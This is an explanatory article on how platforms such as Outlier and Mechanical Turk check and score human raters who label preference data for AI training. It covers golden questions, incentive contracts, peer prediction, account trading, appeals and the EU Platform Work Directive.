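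These signs appear mostly in prose. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes an OpenAI project in which contractors read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and critique several answers. The summary and critique may show that a contractor used a chatbot, but the rating can't. A rater who let a chatbot choose the better cover letter and then explained the choice in their own words would leave few signs of it apart from working quickly. The chatbot's choice might be a good one, but a developer can get labels from AI directly, and it pays people partly to find out where they disagree with AI.

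A few raters may want to do damage. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. The contractor doubted that this mattered much with hundreds of other people rating. If 80% of careful raters prefer answer A, replacing 5% of the labels with random choices lowers A's share to 78.5%, and replacing them with reversed labels lowers it to 77%. A single rater who deliberately picks the worst answers has little effect, and would fail clear golden questions even more often than someone who guesses.

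### Accounts that change hands

Outlier pays more in rich countries than in poor ones, so a European or American account is valuable to someone in Kenya or India. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes how account owners in rich countries let other people do the tasks and split the pay with them. The workers connect through residential proxies, which make the connection appear to come from a private home in the owner's country.

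The reporters posed as traders. A man with a Kenyan phone number, in a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members, began opening an Outlier account with the reporters' Spanish phone number. He said he prepared ten false accounts for work each day. The reporters stopped at Outlier's request for photo identification. They also paid another seller $70 for an account and $30 for software to avoid detection, but he demanded $50 more and never handed over the account. The figure of ten accounts a day may be exaggerated too, since sellers who cheat customers may also overstate their stock.

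When the reporters advertised for people to work on an account for 40% of its earnings, experienced workers in Kenya replied. One showed them a Canadian account he had used the previous week, whose owner let him keep half the pay. Another said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts for fraud. Outlier did not answer the reporters' questions directly, but said every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them when necessary.

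A quality score is a poor defence against this trade, because the person using the account may be good at the job and could even raise the owner's score. The man with the Canadian account said that poor work got accounts suspended, so he had a reason to do well.

The labels can still mislead a developer who wants Canadians to judge whether a cover letter suits a Canadian employer, because the rater may be someone from elsewhere who is guessing. Account trading could also undermine checks that compare raters with one another. If one person controls three of the five accounts that judge each pair, that person decides every majority vote, and the platform sees high agreement. Identity checks address both problems more directly than a stricter removal threshold would.

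### Ratings, penalties and bonuses

Mechanical Turk has long given each worker an approval rating, the share of their past tasks that clients approved. Two experiments there tested how well this rating predicts careful work. In the first, 694 people in the United States took a personality survey, 458 with ratings above 95% and 236 with lower ones. About 70% of each group also got three trick questions, such as whether they had ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television. Among those who got the trick questions, 33.9% of low-rated workers failed at least one, compared with 2.6% of high-rated workers.

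The low-rated workers also answered related survey questions less consistently and chose the middle of the scale more often, regardless of the question. Middle answers can therefore come from people who aren't reading as well as those who are hedging.

Adding trick questions didn't improve the high-rated workers' data. The results were much the same in the second experiment, with 537 high-rated workers and unfamiliar trick questions, though the new questions seemed to help somewhat among people who had completed few tasks. The researchers also looked for workers with ratings below 90%, but found no more than 30 in ten days, even after raising the pay from 70 cents to $1.

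The researchers favoured the explanation that the rating system had driven careless workers away, but clients may also have approved bad work. According to *Boomerang* (2019), many clients never reject even terrible work because they don't want to deal with complaints. *A panel for lemons?* (2019), which collected data from 1,875 Mechanical Turk workers, warns that this leniency can make reputation scores less informative. A high rating doesn't help clients tell workers apart if nearly everyone has one.

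The trick questions had right answers, and workers' future income was at stake because clients can restrict tasks to people with high ratings. Because nobody assigned the ratings at random, the results show that a rating can identify careful workers, but not that fear of losing it made them careful. The personality questions had no right answers, so the researchers judged the quality of the responses by consistency and similar signs rather than accuracy.

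*Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) reports an experiment closer to a test of incentives. It tried social and financial schemes on workers doing content analysis, which means answering set questions about material they have looked at. Workers did better than chance overall, but their results depended heavily on how difficult the question was. Accuracy improved when a scheme combined money with a reason to think about what other workers would answer. One such scheme penalised workers for disagreeing with the others.

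This makes sense when most workers can find the right answer, because finding it is then the easiest way to predict what the majority will say. With the two cover letters, the same penalty would give a rater a reason to guess which letter most people like. Workers in the experiment also risked only their pay for a single job, not an account and months of future work.

Workers may share a bias even when a question has a right answer. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* tested a bonus scheme, the peer truth serum, that pays more for matching another worker on an otherwise uncommon answer. It found that the scheme could increase accuracy by up to 80%. This is encouraging for factual questions, but the researchers could measure the improvement only because they knew the right answers.

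Paying more doesn't necessarily produce better work either. In two Mechanical Turk experiments, Mason and Watts (2009) found that higher pay led people to complete more tasks but not to do them better. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) found that bonuses for good work did improve quality, but only on tasks where extra effort produces better results. Extra effort probably helps a rater check whether an applicant holds a certificate, but it may not help them choose between two equally pleasant writing styles.

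Ho and colleagues also noticed that Mechanical Turk workers expected clients to reject very poor work, even without a bonus scheme. Workers who were not offered a bonus therefore still faced some threat of losing pay. Experiments of this kind measure what a bonus adds to that threat. They don't show how people would work without it, and none of them changed the risk of losing an account.

### Why more golden questions help less than expected

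Liu and colleagues used economic theory to study how well golden questions can motivate a rater. In their model, the company announces a contract with a base wage and a bonus for passing a test on n golden questions. The rater then chooses θ, the hidden effort level in Liu and colleagues' version of the Bradley-Terry formula. The company estimates θ by finding the value that best explains the n answers, and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough.

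The two sides want different things:

rater's benefit = G(pay) − E(θ)

company's benefit = μ(θ) − pay

G is what the money is worth to the rater, E is the burden of the effort on the rater, and μ is the value of the labels to the company. The rater is risk-averse. As the rater nears full commitment, extra effort becomes more tiring and adds less to the value of the data.

If the company could see a rater's effort, it would pay for the level it wanted. Since it can't, the rater's pay depends partly on luck in the golden questions, and a risk-averse rater wants higher pay to accept that risk. More golden questions reduce the role of luck, so they should bring the company closer to the result it would get if it could see effort.

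Ordinary statistics suggests this should happen very quickly. With a pass mark of 80%, a rater with a steady 90% chance of matching the key on each question fails about 4% of 20-question tests, as in the earlier example, but only about 0.1% of 100-question tests. With 400 questions, failure is almost impossible.

But a rater who knows this can be less careful. Dropping from 90% to 84% correct raises the chance of failing to only a little over 1% on a 400-question test, compared with about 11% on a 100-question test. A longer test therefore lets the rater safely work closer to the pass mark, although luck still matters near it.

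Liu and colleagues prove that if the company keeps adjusting the test to hold effort at the level it wants, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks no faster than

1/√(n log n)

This rate holds for the worst cases that the paper's assumptions allow. The company's shortfall from the ideal shrinks at least this fast. Increasing the number of golden questions from 100 to 400 reduces the expression by a little more than half. If raters didn't adjust their effort, the variance would shrink exponentially, so a value of 5% at 100 questions would fall to around six in a million at 400.

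The same reasoning probably applies to a removal threshold, although raters in the model can earn a bonus and are never dismissed. A threshold can stop raters from doing almost nothing, but it gives them little reason to do much better than they need to avoid removal.

Raters in the model choose only how hard to try, so it leaves out one of the main worries about scoring, that a rater may record an answer they disagree with because they expect the answer key's author to prefer it. As a result, golden questions look more useful in the model than they would be on close comparisons.

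Liu and colleagues draw two practical rules from the theory. Golden questions should have clear answers, because when opinion is evenly split, the company can't tell a thoughtful rater from one who answers at random. They should also look like the normal tasks, so that raters behave the same way on both. A company should use between a few tens and a hundred of them, since raters can learn to recognise a small set.

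To find suitable questions, they use a reward model to estimate the probability p that people prefer one answer, and pick the pairs with the highest certainty:

certainty = 2 × |½ − p|

A pair scores 0 when the reward model is evenly split and 1 when it is sure. In most of the six preference datasets, the reward model matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time on the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts then check the selected pairs.

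That check matters because the reward model learned from earlier labels and could assign high confidence to an answer that earlier raters chose only for its polish.

### What the Prolific experiment found

Liu and colleagues tried their method on 90 people from Prolific. Each person compared nine pairs of answers and chose the safer answer in each. Two of the pairs were golden questions, and the safer answer was fairly clear in the other seven too. Everyone was paid a base amount, plus a bonus of half that amount if they got both golden questions right.

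For 45 people, the golden questions looked like all the others. For the other 45, each golden question included an instruction to select a particular response, which is a common attention check in surveys. The researchers then compared accuracy on the other seven questions:

| Type of golden question | Got both right | Missed at least one | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looked like a normal task | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
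| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

People who missed a golden question also did worse on the rest of the work, as expected if the questions are a useful check. The natural-looking questions seemed to separate those who failed from those who passed better, with a gap about four points wider. But each version had only 45 people across both groups, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

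One of the instructed questions also conflicted with the main task, which was to pick the safer response. It told raters to choose the response that explained how to use social media to make an ex feel bad, so a rater who kept to the main task would have failed the check.

The experiment shows only that golden questions helped to identify people who were already more accurate. It can't show whether the questions made people more careful, because everyone had the chance of a bonus. Nobody risked losing an account or later work, either. The researchers deliberately chose pairs with clear answers, so the results are reasonable evidence that golden questions can reveal carelessness on easy comparisons, but not a test of how well they work on hard ones.

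### Telling careful raters apart on close comparisons

Members of the same group examined the harder case. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe a rater by η, the share of comparisons the rater makes with care. The rest are coin flips. The first method they consider is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. If p is the chance that a careful rater prefers answer A, and p_e is the chance that the expert does, then

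P(rater agrees with expert) = ½ + 2η(p − ½)(p_e − ½)

When opinion is nearly even, both brackets are close to zero, and the rater's care hardly affects the result. Suppose the expert's tastes are the same as everyone else's. On clear pairs, 95% of people prefer the same answer, and on contested pairs, 60% do. The expected rates of agreement with the expert are:

| Rater | Clear pairs | Contested pairs |
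| --- | --- | --- |
| Always guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Careful on 80% of pairs | 82.4% | 51.6% |
| Careful on every pair | 90.5% | 52% |

On clear pairs, about ten checks are enough to tell the guesser from the fully careful rater, if the platform accepts passing a guesser about 5% of the time and failing a careful rater up to 10% of the time. Telling the two careful raters apart with similar error rates takes about 150 checks. On contested pairs, it takes more than 130,000, which is over two and a half years of work at 1,000 labels a week.

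Real datasets mix clear and contested pairs. Liu and colleagues calculated that on three of the four datasets they examined, an expert would need to inspect 100 to 500 labels per rater to reach a reasonably reliable verdict on that rater. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes the expert knows exactly how opinion is divided. They point out that a company able to pay experts for that much checking could have them do the labelling instead.

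Their alternative is to give a rater some of the same pairs twice. If δ measures how often a careful rater changes their answer, the chance of giving the same answer both times is

P(same answer) = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

This formula doesn't include the expert's opinion or the public's. With δ at 0.2, a rater who is careful on every pair gives the same answer to a repeated pair 90% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs does so 82% of the time. About 160 repeated pairs would be enough to tell the two raters apart, however contested the pairs were.

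The result depends on careful raters being fairly consistent. If they are often unsure about close pairs and δ rises to 0.6, the two rates become 70% and 66%, and the platform needs about 1,200 repeated pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people often gave noticeably different scores to very similar items, so a low δ isn't guaranteed. Liu and colleagues based their comparison on existing datasets and assumed values of δ, not on tests with working raters.

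The repeated-pairs test also can't catch some of the people a platform most needs to keep out. A saboteur who always picks the worse answer is perfectly consistent, and a chatbot may be too. A platform would still need clear golden questions to catch saboteurs and some other check to catch chatbots.

How a platform uses the results also matters. Liu and colleagues compared a pass-or-fail bonus with pay that rises steadily with the share of consistent answers. The company's shortfall from the ideal again shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with the pass-or-fail bonus, but in proportion to 1/n with steadily rising pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the first shortfall to about 44% of its original size and the second to 25%. A removal threshold is a pass-or-fail rule, so this result gives a platform with many checks one reason to prefer gradual rewards. However, according to the earlier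 golden-questions paper, steadily rising pay gives the company less precise control over the effort a rater chooses.

Even a perfect measurement of η would show only how often a rater tries, not how well they judge. A rater who always checks certificates and one who always reads closely for style are both fully careful, but they could disagree about every pair of letters like those in the example. To rank one rater above the other, a platform would have to decide which criterion matters more.

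## Which checks leave room for honest doubt?

A platform needs checks that keep out people who click at random but don't punish a careful rater for preferring either cover letter. Researchers, campaigners and lawmakers have proposed changes to how platforms score raters, what happens after a low score and what the law requires. Nobody seems to have tested these changes on the preference labels of raters who could lose their accounts. Support for them comes from theory, tasks with right answers and other kinds of platform work.

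### Test only what has a clear answer

Liu and colleagues recommend using golden questions only where one answer is plainly better. This would remove much of the pressure to guess what the key's author prefers. In the earlier example of a 20-question review, a careful rater's only failures came from six questions of taste, so the rater would never fail without them.

The drawback of using only easy golden questions is that nobody checks the close comparisons. A rater who notices this can safely guess on close pairs, though the lack of checks also lets raters label them honestly, as the developer wants. The platform could get a rough check on effort by repeating some of these pairs.

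The platform also needs enough answers before it acts, because chance strongly affects the results of short reviews. Suppose a rater who fails a 20-question review gets 100 more golden questions, and the platform acts only if the rater scores below 80% on those too. A rater who matches the key 85% of the time fails the short review 17% of the time, but fails both only about 1% of the time. A rater who matches it 75% of the time still fails both about half the time, and someone flipping a coin almost always does.

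A rater would need 500 hours of work to answer 100 golden questions if one task in ten is golden and each task takes half an hour. The platform would therefore need a much higher share of golden questions during the second stage, and a bad rater would keep working until that stage ended.

Developers could also ask raters for their confidence separately from their preference. "Slightly better" can mean that the rater is sure of a small difference or unsure about a large one. With two questions, the rater could record a strong preference for the truthful letter but only 60% confidence. A developer could then train the reward model to predict a 60% chance for that letter, which gives it a lead of 0.41 points, instead of treating the choice as certain.

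The extra question about confidence adds a few seconds to each task. It also won't work if raters think admitting doubt makes them look bad. The freelancers in Almog's experiment gave up accuracy to avoid looking unsure, so the platform would probably have to hide the confidence answers from reviewers and keep them out of the quality score.

### Paying for "I'm not sure"

A platform could instead make admitting doubt profitable. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment rule under which workers earn more on average by skipping any question on which their confidence is below a chosen level, T. The client hides G golden questions among the others and pays

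pay = maximum × T^G × the product of the golden-question scores

where a right answer scores 1/T, a skipped question scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0.

In their example, T is one half, there are three golden questions and the maximum is 80 cents. The reward starts at 10 cents, doubles with each right answer and drops to zero after any wrong one. A worker who gets two golden questions right and skips the third earns 40 cents. Answering the third pays 80 cents if the answer is right and nothing if it is wrong, so a worker who is 60% sure averages 48 cents by answering, while one who is 40% sure averages only 32.

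Comparing two answers requires a confidence threshold T above 50%. A rater is always at least 50% sure of the answer they prefer, so a reward that doubles with each right answer never makes skipping worthwhile. With T at 75%, the reward starts at about 34 cents and grows by a third with each right answer, so a rater who is 60% sure does better by skipping.

Shah and Zhou proved that theirs is the only rule that rewards skipping in this way and also pays the minimum to anyone who gets every attempted golden question wrong. Without that second condition, a client could add up points instead, paying a third of the maximum for each right answer and 75% of that for each skip. The two rules pay:

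| Worker's answers to three golden questions | Multiplying (T = 75%) | Adding (T = 75%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All right | 80 cents | 80 cents |
| All skipped | 34 cents | 60 cents |
| All guessed, on average | 10 cents | 40 cents |
| Two right, one wrong | 0 cents | 53 cents |

In preliminary Mechanical Turk experiments with more than 900 worker-task pairs, the multiplying rule significantly reduced error rates for the same or less money. A later version of *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) rederived Shah and Zhou's core results from a general theory of truthful scoring, so the mathematics is well supported.

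The rule is harder to apply to preference labels because Shah and Zhou assume that every question has exactly one correct answer. When two responses are close, a rater with a firm opinion would still skip if unsure which one the key's author preferred. The multiplying rule is also harsh. A rater who answered 20 golden questions, with an 85% chance of matching the key on each, would lose the whole reward about 96% of the time, much like the withheld pay that raters already fear.

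The adding rule would fit a quality score better. Suppose a platform gives three-quarters of a point for "I'm not sure" in a 20-question review with a pass mark of 16. The rater who is certain about 14 questions and undecided on six would score 18.5 and pass every time. But someone could pass by answering four obvious questions correctly and skipping the other 16, so the platform would need to limit skipping. It should also offer "I'm not sure" and "tie" as separate choices, since a rater may be certain that two answers are equally good.

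### Scoring raters against one another

Peer prediction scores answers without an answer key, which addresses the problem of a key that reflects only its author's taste. It compares one person's answers with other people's, using a formula meant to reward honesty. Liu and colleagues cite work on contracts of this kind from as early as 2005.

Simple agreement would be easy to exploit, because two raters who always chose the first answer would always agree. A version by Dasgupta and Ghosh from 2013 corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway:

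score = agreement on the same pairs − agreement on different pairs

Suppose the platform shuffles the order of the answers, and two honest raters agree on 80% of the pairs they both see. If the platform compares one rater's choice on one pair with the other's choice on an unrelated pair, the choices match 50% of the time. The raters' score is the difference between these two rates, 0.30. Two raters who always choose the first answer match 100% of the time in both comparisons, so they score zero.

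But raters can score higher than they would by answering honestly if they coordinate on something easy to see. If two raters always choose the longer answer, they agree on every shared pair but match only 50% of the time on unrelated ones, so their score is 0.50. They can do this without talking to each other, as long as both expect others to favour length. If everyone else picks the longer letter, and truthful letters are longer half the time, a rater who checks certificates scores zero, the same as someone clicking at random.

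A platform could add golden questions in which the longer answer is clearly worse. That would catch raters who rely on length, but raters might share a different shortcut, such as tone. Liu and colleagues doubt that such methods suit preference labels at all, because people can legitimately want different things. Peer prediction therefore seems safer for factual checks than for deciding whether a rater keeps an account.

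### Making a mistake cheaper

A removal threshold creates a very large penalty at one point on the scale. If a rater needs 16 matches out of 20, the first four misses cost nothing, but the fifth could cost $3,480 in the earlier example. A graded bonus would spread the penalty across all misses. For a rater earning $435 a week, a bonus of up to 10% that rose steadily with the score would make each miss cost about $2.18.

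In theory, when checks are plentiful, pay that rises steadily with the quality score beats a pass-or-fail bonus. Liu and colleagues prove that no other kind of contract approaches the ideal result at a faster rate. But even a small bonus gives raters some reason to favour the work the platform measures, as Holmstrom and Milgrom showed. A small bonus also does little to stop someone who earns enough from the base wage by clicking at random, so platforms would still need to remove people for clear fraud or for making no effort.

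Retraining is another alternative to removal. It helps when a rater has misunderstood the instructions, but it can do harm when the disagreement is about taste. If the trainer teaches everyone to prefer the polished letter, the raters will agree more and share the trainer's bias. The platform would also have to pay raters for the training time, or retraining would be another unpaid suspension.

Paying raters for finished work even when a reviewer rejects it would make it less risky for them to give an unusual label, though they would still fear losing future work. Mercor's written policy comes close, since it says Mercor pays for genuine recorded hours even if the work is poor. If a platform pays $7.50 per comparison and rejects 5%, paying for the rejected ones raises the cost of each accepted label to about $7.89. The bigger problem is that some spammers would get paid too, unless the platform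 made an exception for proven fraud.

### Reasons and appeals

An appeal that can restore a lost account makes it less risky to submit an unusual label. Most of the evidence about appeals comes from ride-hailing. *FareShare* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in Washington State which found that platforms reversed 80% of account deactivations when drivers appealed.

That doesn't mean that 80% of all deactivations were wrong, because drivers with good cases are more likely to appeal. If 200 of 1,000 deactivated drivers appealed and 160 won, the proven error rate would be 16%. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that in a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared. Both findings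 still suggest that platforms make many mistakes that a second review can correct.

Simet and Bacciarelli also describe drivers in about a dozen countries who accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and endanger their accounts. This is direct testimony that fear of a bad score changes how people work, although deciding whether to accept a ride is very different from choosing between two answers.

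Washington's law gives ride-hailing drivers notice, a just-cause standard and a panel that includes a neutral third party acceptable to both sides. The panel can make binding decisions and award back pay, normally based on the driver's average earnings over the previous 12 weeks. In the earlier example of eight weeks without work, back pay would return the full $3,480. This makes even a slow appeal valuable, though it doesn't help drivers pay the rent while they wait.

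Appeals also take work. Before Nagaraj Rao and colleagues built a tool for the drivers' union, calculating lost wages and writing a report took two to three hours per case. An appeal about a cover letter might involve less paperwork but be harder to decide. A panel can establish whether a driver missed a pickup, but it may not know any better than the first reviewer which of two letters is better. It could at least overturn the grade when both choices are reasonable.

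Fairwork, a research project based at Oxford, rates employers on five principles. One of them, fair management, calls for a clear way for workers to challenge decisions, including those made by AI systems. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025) applied the principles to Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian social enterprise that labels data and subcontracts work to partners in conflict zones. The company made 14 changes during the assessment and scored 6 out of 10.

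This shows that a data-labelling company can change its practices when outsiders examine them. But the score combines pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, so it doesn't measure how fairly the company handles appeals or dismissals. Humans in the Loop describes its mission as connecting refugees to ethical work, and it cooperated closely with the researchers. A platform with hundreds of thousands of contractors might respond differently.

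### What European law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, made several of these protections part of EU law. It applies to work done in the EU, expressly including online work, wherever the platform is based. Its rules on automated management protect self-employed people as well as employees. It therefore appears to cover someone in Vienna who rates answers on Outlier, but not someone doing the same tasks in Nairobi or Manila.

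Platforms must tell workers in advance what their automated systems measure, which factors matter most, and the grounds for suspending an account or refusing pay. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. If software took or supported the decision, the platform must give the worker written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

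The directive also forbids platforms from punishing people for complaining. That rule would have mattered to the Remotasks freelancers who lost their accounts after asking about missing pay, if they had worked in the EU.

These protections have some gaps. The right to written reasons and review doesn't cover "business users", which another EU law defines as those who offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary. Raters work for companies, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply to them, but a court might have to decide. The right to reasons may not apply if a human reviewer rejects a task without help from software. And a manager who approves every suspension the software suggests could satisfy the wording of the human-decision rule without giving the rater much protection.

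Only four EU countries put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Simet and Bacciarelli had named three of these countries, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, the day before the deadline. The fourth seems to be Lithuania, which is listed with those three among the topics of a Hungarian report, Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

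A directive normally binds private companies only through national law, so most raters in the EU can't yet rely on it against a platform. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Older laws can still have an effect, as in August 2026, when Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems.

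### The complaints about Outlier

Raters have also turned to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. On 27 October 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI on behalf of Outlier workers, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), noyb accuses the company of invasive tracking and of forcing workers through biometric identity checks. The complaints also say that Scale AI did not answer workers' requests for their own data (Rijo, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, 2026).

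Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate", according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). It said it discloses its practices, that contributors consent to them, and that the tools help it verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' information and pay people accurately. No regulator had ruled on the complaints when these reports appeared.

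The complaints are about privacy, so a victory for noyb wouldn't show that Outlier scores people unfairly. The part about data requests could still help raters, because those who get their own records may be able to find out which grade or warning led to a suspension.

Outlier's rules on screen monitoring relate more directly to removal. On some projects, software captures the rater's screen about once a minute. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single capture. A rater can refuse the monitoring and stay on Outlier, but can't do paid sessions on projects that require it.

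Even a very accurate detector makes mistakes if it runs often enough. At 29 hours a week, it would check 1,740 captures. If it wrongly flagged one capture in 10,000 (an invented rate), an honest rater would have about a 16% chance of at least one false flag each week. A human check before any suspension would catch some of those errors.

### Would detailed reasons help cheats?

The platforms' objection that detailed reasons help cheats is a serious one, since AlgorithmWatch found people selling software to evade Outlier's checks.

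Keeping the rules secret can put honest raters at a disadvantage, though. Someone who runs dozens of accounts can learn the rules by trial and error, while an honest rater has only one account and may not get another chance after being removed.

A platform can also tell a rater what it thinks they did while keeping the technical evidence private. It could write, "We believe another person used this account on 3 May", and the rater could then show that they had been travelling. A neutral reviewer could examine the private evidence in a dispute. The directive similarly lets judges order platforms to disclose confidential evidence under protection.

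Disputes about quality need less secrecy than disputes about fraud. If a rater lost points over the cover letters, the platform could show them the letters, the expected answer and the reviewer's reasons. If the pair was a golden question, the platform would then have to replace it, which would take some expert time. But an objection to a golden question may reveal a mistake in the answer key that would otherwise have lowered other raters' scores too.

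### What a dataset's documentation should disclose

People who train models on public preference data rarely know how the platform scored the raters. An invented dataset might disclose this:

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Scoring rule | 20 golden questions a week; exact matches only; pass mark of 16 |
| Removal rate | The platform removed 60 of 500 raters: 35 for low scores, 15 for suspected fraud and 10 for other reasons. Five of 12 appeals succeeded. |
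| Target time | 15 minutes; no pay for extra time; raters skipped 8% of tasks |
| Treatment of ties | Raters could choose a tie; the developer left ties out of training |

From the scoring rule, a researcher could tell whether a tie was safe or risky for the rater, and then judge what a high or low tie rate might mean. The removal rate would show how real the threat was and how much the pool of raters changed. The researcher could use the target time and the length of the answers to estimate how many minutes raters had left to check facts. Knowing how ties were handled would show whether hedged labels affected the model or were dropped before training.

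Developers may need to demand these figures in their contracts, because the platform holds them. The directive requires platforms to give authorities and workers' representatives figures on the number of workers, their hours and their income, but not on removals. A 2024 Colorado law requires ride-hailing companies to report deactivations periodically, as Nagaraj Rao and colleagues note, so a similar duty for rating platforms seems practical.

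Platforms that worry raters would game a published pass mark could wait until the project ends and publish the rule with the data. They could also release each rater's unmerged labels, with random identification numbers instead of names. If they published the dates of their reviews too, researchers could check whether a rater chose more ties after a low score.
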